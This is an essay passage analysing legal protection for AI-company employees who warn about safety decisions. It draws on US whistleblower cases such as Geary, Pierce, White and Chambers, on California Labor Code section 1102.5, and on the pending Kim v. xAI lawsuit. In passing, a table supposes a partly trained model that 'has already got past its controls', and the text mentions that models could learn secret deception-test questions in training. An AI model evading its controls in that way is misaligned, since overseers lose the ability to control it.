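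A fairer test is whether the missing fact bears on the reason for the decision. Legislators who rejected the thirty-day bill because they believed developers already tested for months might have voted differently had they known of a two-week schedule. But if their reason was fear that developers would move abroad, they might well have voted the same way. In that case the employee's fact is less urgent, though legislators might still want it when they next consider the subject.

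### Whether managers' profits weaken their authority

Managers may deserve less deference than officials because they gain from the risk. A company can't lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. A company worth $500 billion might expect $10 billion in profit from releasing a model early, with a 1 in 200 chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. Its expected loss is at most $2.5 billion, so the release looks profitable to the company. The expected damage to everyone is $25 billion, two and a half times the profit.

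Companies don't receive all the benefits of their products either, so they can also be too cautious. If the early release would save hospitals and software companies $30 billion, society should want it despite the danger. Managers also have non-financial reasons to avoid a catastrophe, such as not wanting to kill anyone.

Leakers have interests too. In a passage Appleby quotes, Sagar notes that subordinates may have "axes to grind", while reporters have careers to make and publishers have advertising to sell. This is one reason he wants leakers to identify themselves. Kumar and Santoro would ask instead whether the discloser expects to lose more than they gain. An AI employee who risks millions of dollars in shares will often pass that test, but one about to join a competitor may not.

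An employee's grudge matters little if the employee produces a test schedule that a regulator can check. It matters more if the employee says only that the tests were inadequate, just as a manager's financial interest matters when the manager says the tests were adequate.

### Disclosing the facts without overriding the decision

On a middle position, disagreement can justify disclosing facts needed for a public decision, but not overriding that decision. The employee in case A could tell a regulator or a legislative committee when the tests started and stopped, and what reasons managers gave for shortening them. The employee could not sabotage the release, or give frightening test results to a newspaper the night before to force a delay. The position would have to be limited to serious dangers to outsiders. Otherwise, employees who disliked their company's advertising could use it to justify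 giving legislators the marketing plan.

This answers much of the objection. Managers still make the decision unless someone with the authority to stop them intervenes. The unilateralist's curse also matters less. If one of the 200 employees wrongly thinks that a sensible decision is reckless and sends a regulator two dates, the regulator can ask the company about them and end the inquiry. An unnecessary inquiry wastes some time, but cancelling a good product would be a much bigger mistake. The managers' wider knowledge is still useful, because they can tell the regulator what the employee didn't know.

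But the position fails where secrecy is part of the decision. Sagar imagines that Americans debate whether to eavesdrop on German leaders and decide to do it. If a leak started the debate, the Germans already know, and the Americans can no longer have the policy they chose. A developer might similarly keep secret the questions it uses to test whether a model will deceive people. An employee could publish the questions so that the public can judge whether they are any good. But later models might then learn them in training, which would make the questions useless whatever the public decides. The employee could avoid this by showing them in confidence to a government agency with the expertise to judge them.

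Choosing which facts to disclose can also influence the decision. The statement "The developer tested the model for two weeks" may be true and still mislead a committee that doesn't know an outside laboratory tested it for six more. An honest employee would include the facts that support the managers' case, but someone who has spent months arguing with them may not recognize those facts.

The position's implications are less clear when officials know the facts and the public doesn't. Officials who review a model under the June 2026 executive order might learn that its developer tested it for only two weeks, and decide to do nothing. Sagar would probably respect their decision, while Delmas would ask whether the public ought to be debating it. It seems reasonable for an employee to tell members of Congress, who are supposed to supervise those officials. Going to the press is harder to justify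 while that option remains.

The position is also wrong when there is no time for a public decision. If the company will release the model on Friday and the legislature next meets in January, telling a committee about the tests won't prevent anything. Lochridge had evidence that the maker of Titan's viewport had certified it for only a fraction of the planned depth. An employee with evidence that good shouldn't have to wait, because the likely harm can justify a public warning on its own. An employee who only thinks that two weeks was too short doesn't have that justification, and may have to watch the release go ahead.

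## How courts have treated employees who disagreed about safety

When a dismissed employee sues, the court usually decides whether the employer could legally punish them for speaking, not whether they were right to speak. Judges have developed several tests to separate reports that the law protects from arguments about what the employer should do. The leading cases concern steel pipe, a medicine for diarrhoea, college courses on an air base and police patrols. None is about AI, but people at AI companies have many of the same arguments.

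### George Geary's warning about steel pipe

George Geary sold pipe to the oil and gas industry for United States Steel for fourteen years. He believed that the company hadn't adequately tested a new casing for use under high pressure, and that the casing could seriously endanger anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions". He agreed, but kept objecting and eventually went to a vice-president. The company re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it. United States Steel dismissed Geary without notice in July 1967.

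In *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania had to assume that Geary's account was true because the trial court had dismissed his lawsuit before hearing any evidence. The company denied that Geary had caused the casing to be withdrawn, and offered to prove that it had sold the casing for several years without incident. No court ever determined whether the casing was dangerous.

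Geary lost four to three. The majority held that an at-will employee cannot sue if his own complaint reveals a plausible and legitimate reason for the dismissal, and the dismissal violates no "clear mandate of public policy". The legitimate reason was that Geary had "made a nuisance of himself" by going over his superiors' heads, and the company wanted to keep order. The majority accepted that he meant well, but thought most dismissed employees could claim the same. They also feared that the threat of lawsuits would make employers hesitate to judge their staff. Courts in other states had ruled for workers dismissed for refusing to commit perjury or for claiming injury compensation, but the majority thought public policy was much clearer in those cases.

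Geary's success counted against him. He argued that continuing to sell the casing might have exposed the company to criminal and civil liability. The majority called this speculation, particularly because the company had allegedly stopped selling it. The majority also took the withdrawal as a sign that the company hadn't dismissed him out of spite. An employee whose warning works may therefore find it harder to show that there was anything unlawful to prevent.

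Justice Roberts, dissenting, thought the withdrawal showed that Geary was right. Pennsylvania courts already compensated people injured by defective products, so Roberts considered preventing such injuries to be public policy too. He also argued that Geary had a legal duty to tell his employer what he knew, so the company had dismissed him for speaking when it could also have dismissed him for keeping quiet. Roberts's argument is appealing, but it would allow almost anyone dismissed after complaining about a product's safety to sue, which is roughly what the majority feared.

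The majority did remark that employers' power to dismiss was especially open to abuse when an employee has to exercise independent, expert judgment about product safety. Geary, a salesman, had no such duty, but someone who tests AI models for dangerous capabilities plainly does. The remark could therefore help AI researchers, although it was not part of the holding and the judges did not say that such an expert would win.

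### Grace Pierce's objection to saccharin

Six years later, Dr Grace Pierce, who had that kind of expertise, lost her case in New Jersey. She directed research on therapeutic drugs at Ortho Pharmaceutical. In 1975 she was the only physician on a team developing liquid loperamide, a treatment for diarrhoea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, a sweetener that some people suspected of causing cancer. At first the whole team thought the formula was unsuitable for the United States. A version with less saccharin might have taken about three months to develop. Then everyone except Pierce decided to go ahead with the proposed formula, apparently because the marketing division told them to.

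*Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980) concerned an employee, Pierce, who believed that continuing with a project would violate her Hippocratic oath. Her supervisor took her off the project, and she resigned after a meeting that convinced her the company was demoting her. The Supreme Court of New Jersey assumed in her favour that she had lost her job because of the dispute.

Pierce lost her case, but the court's ruling gave employees in New Jersey a new right to sue if their dismissal is contrary to a clear mandate of public policy. The mandate can come from a statute, a regulation, an administrative or judicial decision, or sometimes a professional code of ethics. An employee who can't point to a specific mandate can lose without a trial. Under the New Jersey Courts' model jury instructions, the judge tells the jurors that a particular policy is a clear mandate, and they decide whether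 the dismissal violated it. An employee therefore can't rely on sympathetic jurors to treat the danger itself as a clear mandate.

The majority thought the Hippocratic oath was too general to support Pierce's claim, because it does not specifically forbid research that involves no tests on people. Ortho could not test the drug on people without applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which would then have thirty days to withhold approval, so nobody was at risk when Pierce stopped work. She had also testified that she didn't know whether the formula was unsafe, only that it was controversial, and her lawyer did not plan to offer expert evidence of danger. The majority concluded that this was "a difference in medical opinions", and that chaos would result if one doctor could decide, by conscience, whether a project continued. They said the case would have been "far different" if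 the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on testing the drug on people anyway.

Six justices agreed on the result. The seventh, Justice Pashman, accepted the new rule but thought Pierce should get a trial under it. He listed several codes on medical experiments that she might have relied on, including the Declaration of Helsinki. He thought it unfair to announce a rule and then reject her case because she hadn't written her complaint to fit it. He also denied that she was demanding a veto, since Ortho had reassigned the work and carried on. He pointed out that the FDA might never have learned that a safer formula was possible.

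Pashman's last point is strong, because a regulator can't weigh an alternative that nobody mentions. But Pierce had made it easier for the majority to rule against her by saying only that saccharin was controversial. New Jersey later passed a whistleblower statute under which an employee's reasonable belief that the employer violated public policy can be enough.

### The exclusion for policy decisions in federal law

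Federal employees have more protection than Geary or Pierce did. Section 2302 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5* forbids most federal agencies to punish an employee for disclosing what they reasonably believe is evidence of any of the following:

- a violation of a law, rule or regulation
- gross mismanagement
- a gross waste of public money
- an abuse of official power
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

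The section does not cover the FBI, the CIA and several other intelligence agencies, or officials in policy-making jobs. It also doesn't generally allow employees to give classified information to the press.

The section's definition of "disclosure", which Congress added in 2012, leaves out communications about "policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretionary authority", unless the employee reasonably believes that what they disclose is evidence of something on the list. If private employees had the same law, it would not necessarily rule out complaints in cases A, B and C, even though all three are about lawful decisions. An official who complains that an agency has spent too little on dams is probably criticising policy, but the exception probably applies if the official says that a particular dam is cracking because nobody has repaired it.

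Courts apply the usual test of reasonable belief, except that they also consider essential facts that the employee didn't know but could readily have found out. The employee's motive does not disqualify the disclosure, so someone with a grudge against their manager can still be protected.

### White, on errors that are no longer debatable

John White ran off-duty education programmes at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. In 1992 he told officials that new standards for the colleges teaching there were too rigid, too burdensome and academically unsound. The Air Force said it had lost confidence in his ability to support the standards and moved him to another job at the same pay. In a case that took more than ten years, White argued that he had disclosed gross mismanagement and that the move was retaliation.

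In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the Federal Circuit ruled that criticism of a lawful policy can be protected, rejecting the government's argument that the policy must be unlawful or a gross waste of money. But for a lawful policy to count as gross mismanagement, the employee has to disclose errors so serious that the conclusion that the agency erred is "not debatable among reasonable people".

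The judges interpreted this standard in several ways that help employees. A policy isn't debatable merely because someone once adopted it, since policymakers can be unreasonable. Critics don't have to be unanimous, and the error doesn't have to be blatant. A policy that was debatable at first can stop being debatable if officials keep it out of inertia or to avoid admitting a mistake. An agency cannot defend itself with information that the employee couldn't reasonably have obtained at the time.

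White still lost. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from thirteen institutions, but at least fifty took part in the programme, and some of the letters objected only to parts of it. An Air Force report in 1995 found the benefits insignificant compared with the extra work and cost, and the programme had ended by 1996. The judges replied that a programme can still be debatable when an agency abandons it. White's lawyer admitted that reasonable people could disagree. The same court was still using this test in 2017, in *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board*.

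The test does not apply to an employee who reports a suspected violation of law. Such an employee can reasonably believe the agency broke the law even if that is debatable. So an employee with a doubtful legal argument may have more protection than one with a good but debatable argument that a lawful policy is a mistake.

### Chambers, on substantial and specific danger

In 2003 Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told a *Washington Post* reporter and a congressional staff member that her force had too little money and too few officers to keep the public safe. The Department of the Interior put her on leave and dismissed her the following July. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, applied the test from White's case and concluded that she had merely taken one side of a policy debate.

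In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the Federal Circuit held that the Board had used the wrong legal test, because White's case was about gross mismanagement and the statute lists danger to the public separately. Whether the police had enough money was a policy question, but the funding decision could still have created a danger that Chambers was entitled to report. The distinction would also matter at an AI company, where reasonable people might disagree about whether managers should have shortened a test, yet agree that doing so was dangerous.

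The judges named three factors that help show whether a danger is substantial and specific. The likelihood and timing of the harm affect whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm affects whether it is substantial. The judges would not protect a warning about harm that could happen only under "speculative or improbable conditions", and they gave much more weight to harm in the near future than to harm in the distant future. They also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. An employee of the Environmental Protection Agency who says the agency isn't doing enough for the environment would have no protection, but a nuclear engineer who says a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would.

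In *Chambers v. DOI* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied these factors to what Chambers had told the reporter. She had said that accidents were up on the Baltimore-Washington Parkway, where often only two officers patrolled instead of the recommended four. The judges held that this statement was protected because the harm had already begun, she had identified its cause, and her expertise made it reasonable to believe that understaffing was leading to accidents. Her statement that she had asked for $8 million more was not protected, because the figure by itself revealed no danger.

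The judges also reviewed earlier cases and found that the employees who succeeded had specific evidence of past harm, or of detailed circumstances that made harm likely to happen soon. For example, a designer of body armour warned that real mines were far more powerful than those he had been told to design for, so soldiers who relied on the armour might die.

The Merit Systems Protection Board gave Chambers her job back in *Teresa C. Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), more than six years after her dismissal. The department had proved three of its six misconduct charges, including that she had improperly disclosed the budget request. But it also needed clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even without the protected disclosure. Two of the three proven charges concerned incidents from months before the interview, and the department had not disciplined her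 for them until after she spoke to the reporter.

On this issue, the Federal Circuit had told the Board to consider the strength of the department's evidence, the officials' motive to retaliate, and how the department treated similar employees who weren't whistleblowers. An investigator would want to know much the same about OpenAI's dismissals. But the public has to guess at OpenAI's case for the dismissals, which an employer under this statute would have to prove.

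### Applying the tests to cases A, B and C

None of these rulings would bind a California court hearing a case brought by an OpenAI or Anthropic researcher. *Geary* is precedent only in Pennsylvania and *Pierce* only in New Jersey, while *White* and *Chambers* interpret a statute that covers only government employees, as Sayidali and colleagues note. But judges often borrow reasoning from other states, as New Jersey judges did when they discussed *Geary*. California's general whistleblower statute requires a suspected violation of law. Several AI bills in Congress also use the phrase "substantial and specific danger", so courts would probably look to *Chambers* if one of them passed.

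Suppose that courts did apply the tests to the three invented cases, and that each company dismissed the employee for raising the concern.

#### The Pierce test

The employee in case A would probably lose under *Pierce*, because no statute or regulation requires tests to last eight weeks. A duty to avoid harm in a computing society's code would probably be too general, like the Hippocratic oath. The employee in case B would need a law requiring the security measures that managers rejected. Case C is closest to Pierce's situation, because the company is developing something it might later make safe or decide not to release.

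Unlike drugs, AI has no equivalent of the FDA, which both helps and hurts the employee. A judge couldn't assume, as the New Jersey majority did, that a regulator would have to approve the product before it could hurt anyone. But an employee would normally look to a regulator's rules for a clear mandate. The case the majority called "far different", in which a company defies a regulator's refusal, also can't arise where no regulator has the power to refuse.

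#### The White test

Expert disagreement is the main obstacle under *White*. In case A, some respected researchers would probably say that two weeks of good automated tests can be enough. The employee in case B has the security team's advice in writing, but White had thirteen institutions on his side and still couldn't show broad agreement. People outside that team might reasonably have weighed the cost differently. Case C is the hardest, because even evaluators with access to a company's private evidence have found it open to several interpretations.

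The employee's best response is to argue about the decision rather than the size of the risk. Experts who strongly disagree about how dangerous a model is may still agree that managers should spend a day checking for a serious flaw. The rule about available information would also help, because AI companies often restrict employees' access to information. An outside laboratory's extra tests would not defeat a tester's claim if the tester couldn't have known about them, but they might if the tester could have learned about them by asking a colleague.

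#### The Chambers test

*Chambers* is more promising because the employee doesn't have to show that the decision was wrong beyond debate. In case A, the possible harm is grave and the release may be only days away, so two of the three factors favour the employee. The third factor, likelihood, is harder to show. Shorter tests are more likely to miss a dangerous capability, but the employee may have no evidence that the model has one, so a judge could easily call the danger speculative.

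In case B, harm would occur only if someone stole the weights and then misused them, and the employee may know little about how likely either is. Evidence of a past break-in would help the employee's claim a great deal. After the 2008 ruling, the Merit Systems Protection Board found a specific and substantial danger where an employee had complained about security failings and connected them to at least two incidents in which patients threatened medical staff with serious injury.

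The employee in case C would probably lose, because the danger comes from a model that the company has only begun to train. The 2008 opinion repeated an earlier holding that a danger "only potentially arising in the future" is not enough. This could be a bad rule for AI, since the best time to object may be before the model exists.

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring would have faced the same difficulty. A judge might have thought their warning speculative before the attack on Hugging Face, after which they could have pointed to actual harm.

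It is also unclear how a court would treat a small chance of an enormous disaster. The *Chambers* judges tied likelihood to whether a danger is specific and severity to whether it is substantial, so a terrible outcome may not make up for a low probability, even if multiplying the two gives an employee a good moral reason to tell a regulator. The reactor example suggests that courts shouldn't be too strict about likelihood, because even a reactor with poor cooling may be unlikely to melt down in a given year. But the engineer can name the part that might fail and explain what would happen next. People who worry about losing control of AI often can't say which model will cause the harm, how or when, and this vagueness may hurt them in court more than the low probability does.

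#### Facts that would help

Each test requires a different kind of evidence, so a fact that strengthens a case under one test may help little under another.

| Case | *Pierce* | *White* | *Chambers* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: shorter tests | A regulation requiring the tests that the company skipped | Records showing that earlier models' worst flaws appeared only after the second week, and no reason to expect this model to differ | A test result showing a particular dangerous capability, with the release only days away |
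| B: weaker security than advised | A law requiring the measures that managers rejected | Agreement among outside experts, including some who usually favour speed, that the repair was cheap and necessary | A recent break-in through the same weakness |
| C: training a stronger model | A regulator's order to improve the safeguards first | The managers' own analysis concluding that the safeguards would fail | Evidence that the partly trained model has already got past its controls |

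How an employee describes the concern matters too. Pierce's testimony that saccharin was "controversial" was honest, but it gave the majority a reason to treat her case as a difference of opinion. A tester should say what the model might do, to whom and how soon, and give the evidence. A tester who admits to not knowing these things may lose even if the model later turns out to be dangerous.

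## Why laws that require a violation leave these employees exposed

Most people who build frontier models in the United States work in California, so a dismissed employee's lawyer would probably look first at section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. The Institute for Law & AI's guide *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls it the most important existing protection for these employees. Its protection is violation-based, meaning it covers only reports of a suspected breach of law, but in most other ways it favours employees.

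### The steps of a claim under section 1102.5

Suppose the tester in case A works in San Francisco and emails a manager that two weeks is too short a time to test a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. The company fires the tester because of the email.

The section protects people like the tester. According to the text on FindLaw, it applies to employees whether or not making the report was part of their job, which matters for safety staff because much of their work is reporting problems. It also bars employers from punishing someone they expect to report a violation, or someone whose relative has reported one. But it covers only employees, so a freelance tester may have no claim.

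The manager is also a suitable recipient, because employees can report to a government or law enforcement agency, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that a report can qualify for protection even if the recipient already knew about the misconduct, according to Morgan Lewis' *California Supreme Court Expands Scope of Whistleblower Protections* (2023).

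The tester must also have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. A mistaken belief can meet this test. Manuel Contreras thought his employer, Green Thumb Produce, was breaking California's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues with similar duties. The Act forbids only differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and he didn't think any of these explained his pay. A jury awarded him more than $182,000, the National Law Review reports. The trial judge overturned the verdict on his whistleblower claim, but an appeal court restored it in 2025. The appeal judges thought a person without legal training could easily misread the state's guidance as Contreras had, especially after a deputy labor commissioner told him there might be a violation, according to Manatt's *Reasonable—But Incorrect—Belief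 Can Support Whistleblower Claim in California*.

But the judges also wrote, in a passage quoted in Lewitt Hackman's *Wage Complaints in California*, that an employee can't rely on a supposed violation of a law that doesn't exist. Contreras had misread a real law, but the tester in case A has no law to misread, because no statute or regulation sets how long a developer must test a model.

A warning about lawful conduct doesn't meet this requirement. If the company's lawyer asks which law the tester thought it was breaking, an honest tester has to say that there wasn't one, but that two weeks was dangerous. Even evidence of severe danger might not protect the tester. LawAI gives the example of a company that releases a model after its tests show that the model can give a bad actor extremely effective help with bioweapons. A safety tester who reported this to the government would have no protection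 under section 1102.5 unless the company had broken some law. California's newer AI statute, SB 53, protects some warnings of catastrophic risk, but employees with lesser concerns still depend on section 1102.5.

### What the employer has to prove

An employee who reasonably suspected a violation is in a much stronger position, because section 1102.6 moves part of the burden of proof to the employer. Justice Kruger explained how in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), writing for a unanimous California Supreme Court. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG through a chain of hardware stores. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong colour, so that the stores would have to sell it cheaply and PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. He complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance.

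A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext. Kruger held that Lawson didn't need to show this. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal, even if the employer also had legitimate reasons. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, as in Chambers's case, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. California's legislature adopted this rule in 2003, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

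Employers can still win at this stage. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *County Defeats Whistleblower Claim That Employee Was Working Below Her Classification* describes a 2022 case in which a county had strong evidence that an employee was insubordinate, disrespectful and dishonest. But the legal rule would help employees in disputes like those at OpenAI, because the company would have to do more than point to a workplace rule they had broken. It would not help the tester in case A, whose claim does not reach this stage.

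Section 1102.5 also does not apply when an employer acts against someone for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. Federal law gives people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but LawAI notes that they must do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who shows a regulator secret test results about a danger that breaks no law may therefore be sued as well as fired.

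### James Carter's complaint about a protein shake

The outcome of a 2007 appeal depended on the fact that no law had been violated. James Carter taught and coached basketball at a California high school, where the football coach advised a student to gain weight by drinking protein shakes containing creatine, a legal supplement. About a week after drinking one, the student developed kidney problems and was hospitalized. Carter told the athletic director what the coach had recommended. He later moved to a school in another district, where the coach's wife became interim principal. After two years, that district declined to keep him.

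A jury found that Carter's report was a motivating reason for the district's decision and awarded him $1,185,258. He lost the entire award on appeal. Justice Irion wrote in *Carter v. Escondido Union High School District* (2007) that the decision may have been "arbitrary, misguided and petty", but that no law prohibited it.

Carter had relied mainly on the public policy exception to at-will employment, which Geary and Pierce had also tried to use. In California, the policy must come from a constitution or statute and be well established by the time of the dismissal. Carter pointed to a statute on giving pupils medicine at school. Irion replied that the statute only covered when staff "may" help and prohibited nothing, and that any rule against coaches recommending weight-gaining substances had to come from the legislature.

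Irion also rejected section 1102.5 as a basis for the verdict. The coach had broken no law, and it would have been unreasonable to think he had. Carter had also gone to the athletic director because a student was hurt, not because he thought anyone had broken the law. After Contreras's case, an employee can still have a claim despite being wrong about whether a violation occurred. But an AI developer's employee with a motive like Carter's would probably still have trouble. Such an employee has an excellent reason to warn a manager that people could die, but a warning that doesn't mention the law is poor evidence that the employee suspected a violation.

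Irion saw the dispute as essentially a disagreement between two coaches about what to tell student athletes. A judge could similarly describe case A as a disagreement between the testing team and the product team about a schedule. The conduct in case A could hurt thousands of people, which bad advice about protein shakes can't, but section 1102.5 has no exception for very large dangers.

### Why federal law seldom fills the gap

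No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and subjects, such as railway safety and food, but none for AI workers. OSHA could take up Lochridge's complaint about the Titan submersible because one of these laws protects seamen.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report certain frauds or breaches of the securities regulator's rules. The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg discuss it in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 can also help some AI employees, but only if a company violates securities laws, for example in how it markets its technology or seeks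 investors. A tester who reports that two weeks of testing is too short hasn't reported a fraud on investors unless the company told investors something false about its tests.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act protects employees who complain to OSHA about hazards at work. It would cover a technician who reports faulty wiring in a data centre. But a model that could help a stranger make a pathogen is hardly more dangerous to the company's own staff than to anyone else.

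### Kim v. X.AI

Devin Kim, an engineer dismissed by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is arguing that California's law covers warnings about safety. He sued xAI and its current owner, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026. His lawyers give his account in Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), and no court is known to have tested it.

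Kim says he joined xAI in April 2024 and soon became a prominent advocate of safety work on Grok, its chatbot. In December 2024 he complained that the company gave safety too few resources. In January 2025 he warned that Grok might give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed stronger tests for biological risks and training to make Grok refuse dangerous questions. His supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, allegedly responded to such concerns by saying "AI safety is useless".

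Kim was also studying whether Grok treated racial groups differently. He says he found that it did, sent a written report to the legal department in August, and later presented the findings to Musk. He planned to present to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September. On the Monday of that week, Ba allegedly told him that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him.

#### Turning a safety concern into a suspected breach

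A complaint that only accused xAI of testing Grok too little would fail for the same reason as the tester's complaint in case A. Kim's lawyers therefore argue that his warnings disclosed violations of specific laws.

| Kim's warning, by his account | Law his lawyers cite | How they connect the two | What xAI could answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons, and needed better tests and training | A federal criminal statute on weapons information, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p)(2)(B) | Grok would give instructions to users who xAI knew, or had reason to know, intended violence | The crime requires actual knowledge of what the person intends |
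| Grok discriminated between racial groups | California Government Code § 11549.63 | The code opposes discrimination in AI systems and calls for safeguards | The passage they quote says what "should" happen and sets no penalty |
| Grok was neither safe nor unbiased | California Civil Code § 1770(a)(5), part of a consumer protection law | xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers | Kim's lawyers quote no advertisement making these claims |

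They also cite California's unfair competition law, which reaches unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The argument about weapons shows how hard it is to recast a safety concern as a legal violation. Kim wanted xAI to test Grok more thoroughly. His lawyers argue that without those tests, Grok would probably tell some violent person how to make a weapon, and xAI would then be distributing the information illegally. But a company whose chatbot talks to millions of strangers seldom knows what any one of them intends. The situation might be different if a user announced a plan to bomb something and Grok helped, though a court would still have to decide whether xAI "knows" what people tell its chatbot.

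Kim has to show only that someone in his position could reasonably have suspected a violation, not that xAI committed this crime, and Contreras's case suggests that a jury may get to decide that question. But Kim was mostly warning about what Grok might do later. His lawyers write that he told xAI its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts. xAI could reply that predicting a violation is different from disclosing one.

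He complained in writing to the company's lawyers about racial bias that he says Grok was already showing, which is some evidence that he thought the law was involved. But the statute his own lawyers cite for this complaint may be too weak. Irion rejected Carter's medicine statute partly because it prohibited nothing and carried no sanctions, and xAI could argue much the same about the cited passage, which says what "should" happen.

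Kim alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid safety tests required by the European Union, until Musk intervened. This is the clearest breach alleged in the complaint, but it may not help Kim, because Section 1102.5 covers local, state and federal law, not European law. His lawyers also don't list any European rule among the laws his reports concerned, or say that he reported this episode to anyone.

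Kim's case could depend more on what he wrote at the time than on what his lawyers write now. Emails saying that Grok's answers might be illegal would help him a great deal. If he wrote only that the answers were dangerous, xAI could quote Irion's remarks about Carter's motive.

Kim's evidence that xAI dismissed him because of his warnings seems stronger, if his account is accurate. The timing is suspicious, and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, allegedly told Kim that Ba kept changing the reason for the dismissal. But a jury may not see Hendrycks as neutral, because he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president days before the lawsuit. xAI may also have an explanation it hasn't made public.

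Neither xAI nor SpaceX immediately responded when Reuters asked for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). As of December 2026, news outlets don't seem to have reported an answer from either company or a ruling on Kim's claims. He is asking for damages and a declaration that the companies acted unlawfully. SB 53 probably can't help him, because it took effect more than three months after his dismissal.

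### How the requirement changes what employees report

Kim had lawyers to search the statutes for him after he lost his job. An employee who wants protection has to do a similar search before speaking, because they must already believe there is a violation when they make the report. Few machine learning researchers know the federal law on explosives or California's consumer code. It would be prudent to consult an employment lawyer before sending the email, but this costs money and may take weeks, and in case A the model might be public by then.

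Even a good lawyer may not be able to tell employees clearly whether the law protects them. LawAI observes that whistleblowers often can't predict whether the public policy exception will cover them, because the outcome depends heavily on how a particular court applies it to the facts. In Carter's case, the trial judge and the appeal judges disagreed over a verdict of more than a million dollars.

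The requirement also gives employees a reason to report the wrong thing. Suppose the tester in case A notices that the company's website still promises customers eight weeks of testing. A lawyer would sensibly advise the tester to report the web page, since a false statement to consumers may be illegal. The report might go to a consumer protection office, which asks the company to correct the page. The company does so within the hour and releases the model on schedule. A careful employee could report both problems together, but officials who handle false advertising may not know what to do about the bioweapons problem.

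Some employees presumably say nothing. Ronickher and Rothberg argue that few workers can afford to risk their livelihoods, even for the public good, and LawAI expects that clearer protection would persuade more people to come forward. Both claims are plausible, but it is hard to know how many warnings the violation requirement prevents. An employee may keep quiet out of loyalty, or because their shares are worth more than any court is likely to award them. Others would speak out without protection, as Aschenbrenner did when he sent his memo to board members.

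### The case for requiring a violation

Employers reasonably want to know in advance which dismissals are illegal. California courts require a public policy to have a basis in a statute or constitution partly to give employers this notice, as Irion explains, and partly to stop judges from making policy in the legislature's place. A manager can ask a lawyer whether any law sets a minimum length for tests and get a fairly definite answer. If the manager asked instead whether two weeks of testing is dangerously short, the lawyer would have to hire experts, who would disagree.

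Courts also don't want to run other people's businesses. Irion quotes an earlier decision about a teacher who had reported, among other things, that a male colleague was peering into the girls' locker room. The judges refused to treat this as whistleblowing because they feared "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'" and judges micromanaging workplaces. That worry is reasonable for complaints about staffing, schedules and budgets, which every organisation produces in large numbers, but the locker room report is a poor example because most people would want a teacher to make it.

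The worry is greater at a frontier developer, where raising concerns is part of many people's jobs. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff and each warns a manager about some danger ten times a year. If the law protected all 2,000 warnings, almost anyone the company dismissed from those teams would have made a protected disclosure recently. Once an employee showed that one of these warnings contributed to the dismissal, the company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. It might become reluctant to dismiss safety staff who were bad at their jobs, or to hire many of them. California can reasonably put such a heavy burden on employers partly because section 1102.5 covers a limited range of reports.

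Another argument for requiring a violation is that broad protection would endanger secrets. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, companies could acquire competitors' secrets by hiring away their staff, and published details of dangerous capabilities could help people misuse them. These are better reasons to control who receives a report than to require a violation, because a law could limit protection for warnings about lawful dangers to those that employees give in confidence to a government agency.

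The argument from predictability is also weaker than it appears, because the rule is predictable for an employer only if employees can't find a law that arguably applies. Kim's lawyers found several, including one about explosives, and xAI could hardly have guessed which ones they would choose. An employee who knows nothing about these laws can't rely on them, even if the danger is the same, so the outcome depends partly on legal knowledge.

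The concern about second-guessing managers has more force, but Chambers's case shows that a court can protect a warning of danger without deciding whether the managers were right. A similar case about AI would be harder, because judges can count car accidents more easily than estimate the chance that a model will help someone make a weapon.

Requiring a violation leaves far fewer whistleblowers unprotected in fields where many laws apply. Luskin cites Justice Department statistics in which whistleblowers' tips account for nearly $53 billion, or about 70%, of the money the government recovered in civil fraud cases between 1987 and 2023. Many of those whistleblowers could also hope for a share of the money, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of legal protection alone. But they could point to a well-developed law of fraud, while a tester at an AI company has very little law about testing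 to point to.

Legislators could protect these employees without changing the whistleblower law by regulating testing. If California required eight weeks of dangerous-capability tests, section 1102.5 would protect an employee who reported that a company had stopped after two. This approach works well once legislators know what to require, but some of the people who could tell them would risk their jobs by doing so.

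## Laws and bills that protect warnings of danger without a violation

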